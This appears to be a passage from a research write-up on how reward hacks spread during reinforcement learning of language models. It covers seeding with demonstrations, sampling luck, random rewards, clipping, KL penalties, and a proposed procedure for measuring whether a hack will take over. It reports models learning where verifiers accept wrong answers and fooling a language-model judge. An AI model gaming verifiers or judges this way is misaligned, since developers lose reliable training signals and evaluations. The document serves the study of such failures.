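Demonstrations can change M by teaching the model where to hack. In *Wrong the Same Way*, when the demonstrations showed a wrong answer only on the 16 prompts where it was accepted, 68% of the probability the model gave that answer fell on those prompts, compared with about a quarter when the demonstrations covered all 64 prompts.

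The main experiment began with a pass rate of about 48%. If all prompts influence one another equally, their combined effect at that rate would make the answer more common in the first case and less common in the second, even though the verifier is the same in both. The equivalent in an epidemic would be travelers who brought in a disease and also changed how often local people met.

A team can avoid this problem by measuring M in the seeded model after the injection ends, because that measurement includes the effect of whatever the demonstrations taught the model about where to hack. A value of M from an unseeded run, or from a run with different demonstrations, may not apply to that model.

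### Enough samples for averages to work

A hack that never appears in a rollout can't earn reward. The table gives the chance that a hack never appears, for batches of 1,000 independent rollouts, assuming that the hack rate doesn't change during the run.

| Hack rate | No hack in one batch | No hack in 400 batches |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 37% | 0% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 0% |
| 0.001% | 99% | 2% |
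| 0.0001% | 99.9% | 67% |

*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) shows both extremes in a toy task with a three-color passcode. When the passcode was green-blue-red, the untrained model already succeeded in 60% of attempts, and GRPO raised this to 100% within eight updates. When it was red-red-green, even groups of 256 attempts contained no success for GRPO to reinforce, so the success rate stayed at zero. GRPO might well have learned that passcode after a single success.

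A hack can also lose ground when it is missing from a group, because the group may reinforce something else. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often this happens to a rare correct solution. Since training responds only to the verifier's verdict, the formula works equally well for a hack that always passes:

$$P = (1-\tau)^G - (\mu-\tau)^G - (1-\mu)^G$$

Here G is the group size, μ is the pass rate on the prompt, and τ is the probability of the hack. The first term is the chance that no rollout in the group hacks. The other two terms remove groups in which every rollout passes honestly or every rollout fails, since these provide no learning signal.

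If a prompt yields 10% honest solutions, 2% hacks and 88% failures, P is 49% for groups of eight, so about half of these groups reinforce honest solutions with no hack present. Only 15% contain a hack. P is lower for very small groups, which often give no learning signal, and for very large ones, which usually include a hack. P is 18% for groups of two, 59% for groups of 16 and 27% for groups of 64.

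Plyusov and colleagues simulated a policy with 128,000 possible responses, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of a correct response rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes most correct responses became rarer while a few came to dominate. They found a similar pattern in a language model on a hard math test. The model trained with groups of eight was more accurate on a single try than the one trained with groups of two, but it solved fewer problems when given 256 tries at each.

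Bad luck is less likely to permanently eliminate a hack than a disease. If R is 1.5 and infections are purely random, about 42% of chains that start from a single case die out, and the disease is then gone unless someone reintroduces it. A hack's probability never reaches zero, so the hack can return later in the run. But a series of unlucky batches makes it rarer and slows its growth, so runs with the same setup can end very differently. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a model could fool a language-model judge. Five of ten runs with different random seeds collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

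At 40 hacks per batch, averages are a reasonable guide. At one hack per batch or fewer, a team should predict how many runs the hack will take over rather than how fast it will grow in a particular run. Deng and colleagues think chance discovery also explains why hacking starts sooner with more rollouts per prompt.

### Growth without a reward advantage

Random rewards are a good test of whether a behavior can become more common without a reward advantage, because on average no behavior is rewarded more than any other. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and randomly assigned rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

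Qwen2.5-Math-7B also often reasons in code without running it. Under spurious rewards, the share of these responses rose from 65% to over 90%. The odds at 90% are almost five times the odds at 65%, so M over the run was well above one, even though the behavior apparently had no reward advantage.

Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, the limit that GRPO sets on how far a token's probability can move between sampling phases. With a typical limit of 20%, the algorithm stops reinforcing a token once its probability is 20% higher than when the model sampled it, and stops discouraging it once its probability is 20% lower. A token at 90% can't reach the upper limit, because that would require a probability of 108%, but the algorithm stops discouraging it once it falls to 72%. A token at 2% can reach both limits. Random updates should therefore favor tokens that are already common.

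Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute that clipping explains the better scores. They trained the same model on random rewards with and without clipping. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it, and clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. They also calculate that the training signal before clipping is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments, because a small consistent bias adds up over many updates while random signals mostly cancel out. Rad and colleagues find that clipping has a negligible effect when updates are small.

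For reward hacking, whether common behaviors become more common matters more than whether accuracy improves. Chen and colleagues' results partly support Shao and colleagues on this point. Under random rewards, the model's outputs became steadily less varied with clipping and more varied without it. Clipping may favor what the model already does often, even if it doesn't teach the model anything useful.

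How a model responds to random rewards also depends on the model:

- Chen and colleagues raised the accuracy of a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 updates, using random rewards without clipping. Training became unstable at around update 150.
- *Olmo 3* (2025) found no improvement in its base model and takes this as evidence that test questions had not leaked into the training data.
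- *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes such gains to memorized answers. Qwen3-8B improved greatly when trained with incorrect rewards, while Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B did not.
- *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2 on the same stored rollouts with the same random rewards, and they still ended up with different results. Luck in which responses earned reward can't explain this.

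A behavior can also fail to become more common even when it earns more reward than the alternative. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed after researchers flipped the rewards on 30% of questions, even though right answers still earned more than wrong ones on average.

None of these experiments shows a rare behavior taking over under random rewards, which supports the premise. The habit that Shao and colleagues measured was already in most responses, and clipping should do little to increase a hack that appears in 4% of rollouts. But such a hack may be common on a few prompts. If seeding makes the model hack in 90% of its rollouts on 4% of prompts and never on the rest, the overall rate is 3.6%, and clipping could favor the hack on those prompts. A team can check for this by training a copy of the model with random rewards, as long as the team identifies hacks by what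 the rollouts do and not by the reward they received.

### A threshold on reward advantage

A threshold at M = 1 works much as it does in an epidemic when a hack and its competitors earn different rewards and no KL penalty pulls the model back. This is likely on prompts where the model rarely finds an honest solution, or when the hack earns a bonus on top of the task reward, as "silver" did. As long as the reward gap doesn't change sign, the hack's rate moves in the same direction from any starting point.

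Seeding then affects how soon the hack takes over, but not whether it does. Llama-3.2-3B behaved this way in Countdown-Code. Once seeding stops, the hack should become more common if it earns more reward than the alternatives and less common if it earns less, regardless of how much seeding there was.

Partial repairs to the verifier may not bring M below one. Suppose the hack always passes at first and the alternatives pass 10% of the time. If a repair makes the verifier reject 80% of hacks, the gap in average reward shrinks from 0.9 to 0.1. In the simplest growth equation, the hack still spreads, at a ninth of its former speed. M falls below one only when the verifier rejects more than 90% of hacks. On prompts where every alternative fails, the hack keeps spreading as long as the verifier sometimes accepts it.

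### A threshold on starting frequency

When a hack earns the same reward as an honest solution, policy-gradient training favors whichever is more common. The threshold is the frequency of the most common honest solution on that prompt. A hack that starts above it takes over, and one that starts below it eventually fades. This holds when the model can already solve the task and training uses small updates and little or no KL penalty. With larger updates, or with influence from other prompts, a hack that starts out less common can still take over.

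Seeding can decide the outcome here, because enough demonstrations can push the hack past the threshold above which it grows without them. A withdrawal test, which continues training without the demonstrations, would show the hack fading after a few demonstrations and growing after many. Testing only one number of demonstrations isn't enough to reveal the threshold, and the verifier's error rate doesn't show whether the hack is above it.

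The average hack rate can end where it started even though the rate on every prompt has changed. Suppose that when the demonstrations stop, the hack is ahead on 4% of prompts, where its rate is 40% and the best honest solution's is 20%. On the other 96%, the hack rate is 2.5% and the best honest solution's is 30%. The average hack rate is then 4%. If training on one prompt doesn't affect the others, the hack reaches 100% on the prompts where it was ahead and disappears from the rest, so the average also ends at 4%.

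Training has removed the hack from most prompts, but reward has made the model use it every time on a few. Hack rates for each prompt would show this, but a team that compared only the average rate before and after training would probably call it neutral persistence.

### No threshold under a strong KL penalty

With a strong KL penalty, the hack rate rises gradually with the hack's reward advantage instead of changing sharply at a threshold. Under the policy that best balances reward against the penalty, the odds of hacking equal the reference model's odds times e^(g/β), where g is the hack's average reward minus that of the alternatives and β is the weight on the penalty. The table gives the resulting hack rate when the reference model hacks in 4% of its responses and all the alternatives earn the same average reward.

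| Penalty weight β | Hack earns 0.1 less | Same reward | Hack earns 0.1 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 4% | 4.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.5% | 4% | 10% |
| 0.04 | 0.3% | 4% | 34% |
| 0.001 | 0% | 4% | 100% |

A small reward advantage barely changes the hack rate at a penalty weight of 1, but at 0.001 it determines whether the hack disappears or takes over, so the threshold has in effect returned. Rad and colleagues find that, for wrong answers as a class, doubling the weight of a strong penalty halves the gap between the final error rate and the reference model's.

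Seeding has a lasting effect here only if it changes the reference model. After seeding stops, the hack rate should drift toward the same final level wherever it started. M is above one when the rate is below that level and below one when the rate is above it. An M of one therefore marks the level where the hack rate settles, not a boundary between fading and spreading.

β alone doesn't show how strong the penalty is in practice. In Zhao and colleagues' programming runs, a β of 0.05 kept the hack from appearing, although the formula allows a hack that earns more than its alternatives to grow enormously in the long run.

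### Deciding which threshold applies

A team can find out which threshold applies by measuring M at several hack rates. Nobody has yet tested the procedure proposed below on a full training run.

1. **Stop the injection and count hacks on each prompt.** Also count the most common honest solution on each prompt. If a batch contains fewer than about ten hacks, one run isn't enough to estimate M. The team should then start many runs and record how often the hack takes over.
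2. **Make copies with different hack rates.** Rates of 1%, 4% and 15% would do. The team can fine-tune each copy on the model's own rollouts, including more or fewer of the hacks from each prompt. This changes where the model hacks less than new demonstrations would. All copies need the same reference model.
3. **Continue reinforcement learning in every copy.** The hack should still earn reward. The team skips the first 20 updates, so that the optimizer's leftover effect can pass, and compares the hack's odds in the next 20 batches with its odds in the 20 after that. At a hack rate of 1% and 1,000 rollouts per batch, each set contains about 200 hacks, so chance alone makes M uncertain by about 20% either way. The team therefore needs several runs at each rate.
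4. **Compare M across the copies.** The pattern shows which kind of threshold is likely:

| M at low hack rates | M at high hack rates | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Above one | Above one | The hack has a reward advantage and will spread |
| Below one | Below one | The hack has a reward disadvantage and will fade |
| Below one | Above one | The outcome depends on starting frequency |
| Above one | Below one | The hack rate is settling at a level in between |
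| About one | About one | Neutral persistence, or growth too slow to measure |

5. **Check the explanation.** If starting frequency seems to matter, the hack should gain on prompts where it is ahead of the best honest solution and lose on the others. If the rate is settling at a level in between, the team can change the weight on the KL penalty. If the level doesn't move, the penalty probably isn't the cause. The hack may work on only some prompts and have already taken those over.
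6. **Check that reward is responsible.** This takes two more copies, one with hacking rollouts deleted from training and one with random rewards. If the hack grows in either, something other than its own reward is helping it, and repairing the verifier may not be enough.
7. **Repeat the measurements when training conditions change.** A large rise in the pass rate or a switch to harder problems can move M across one, so a result from update 200 may be wrong by update 600.
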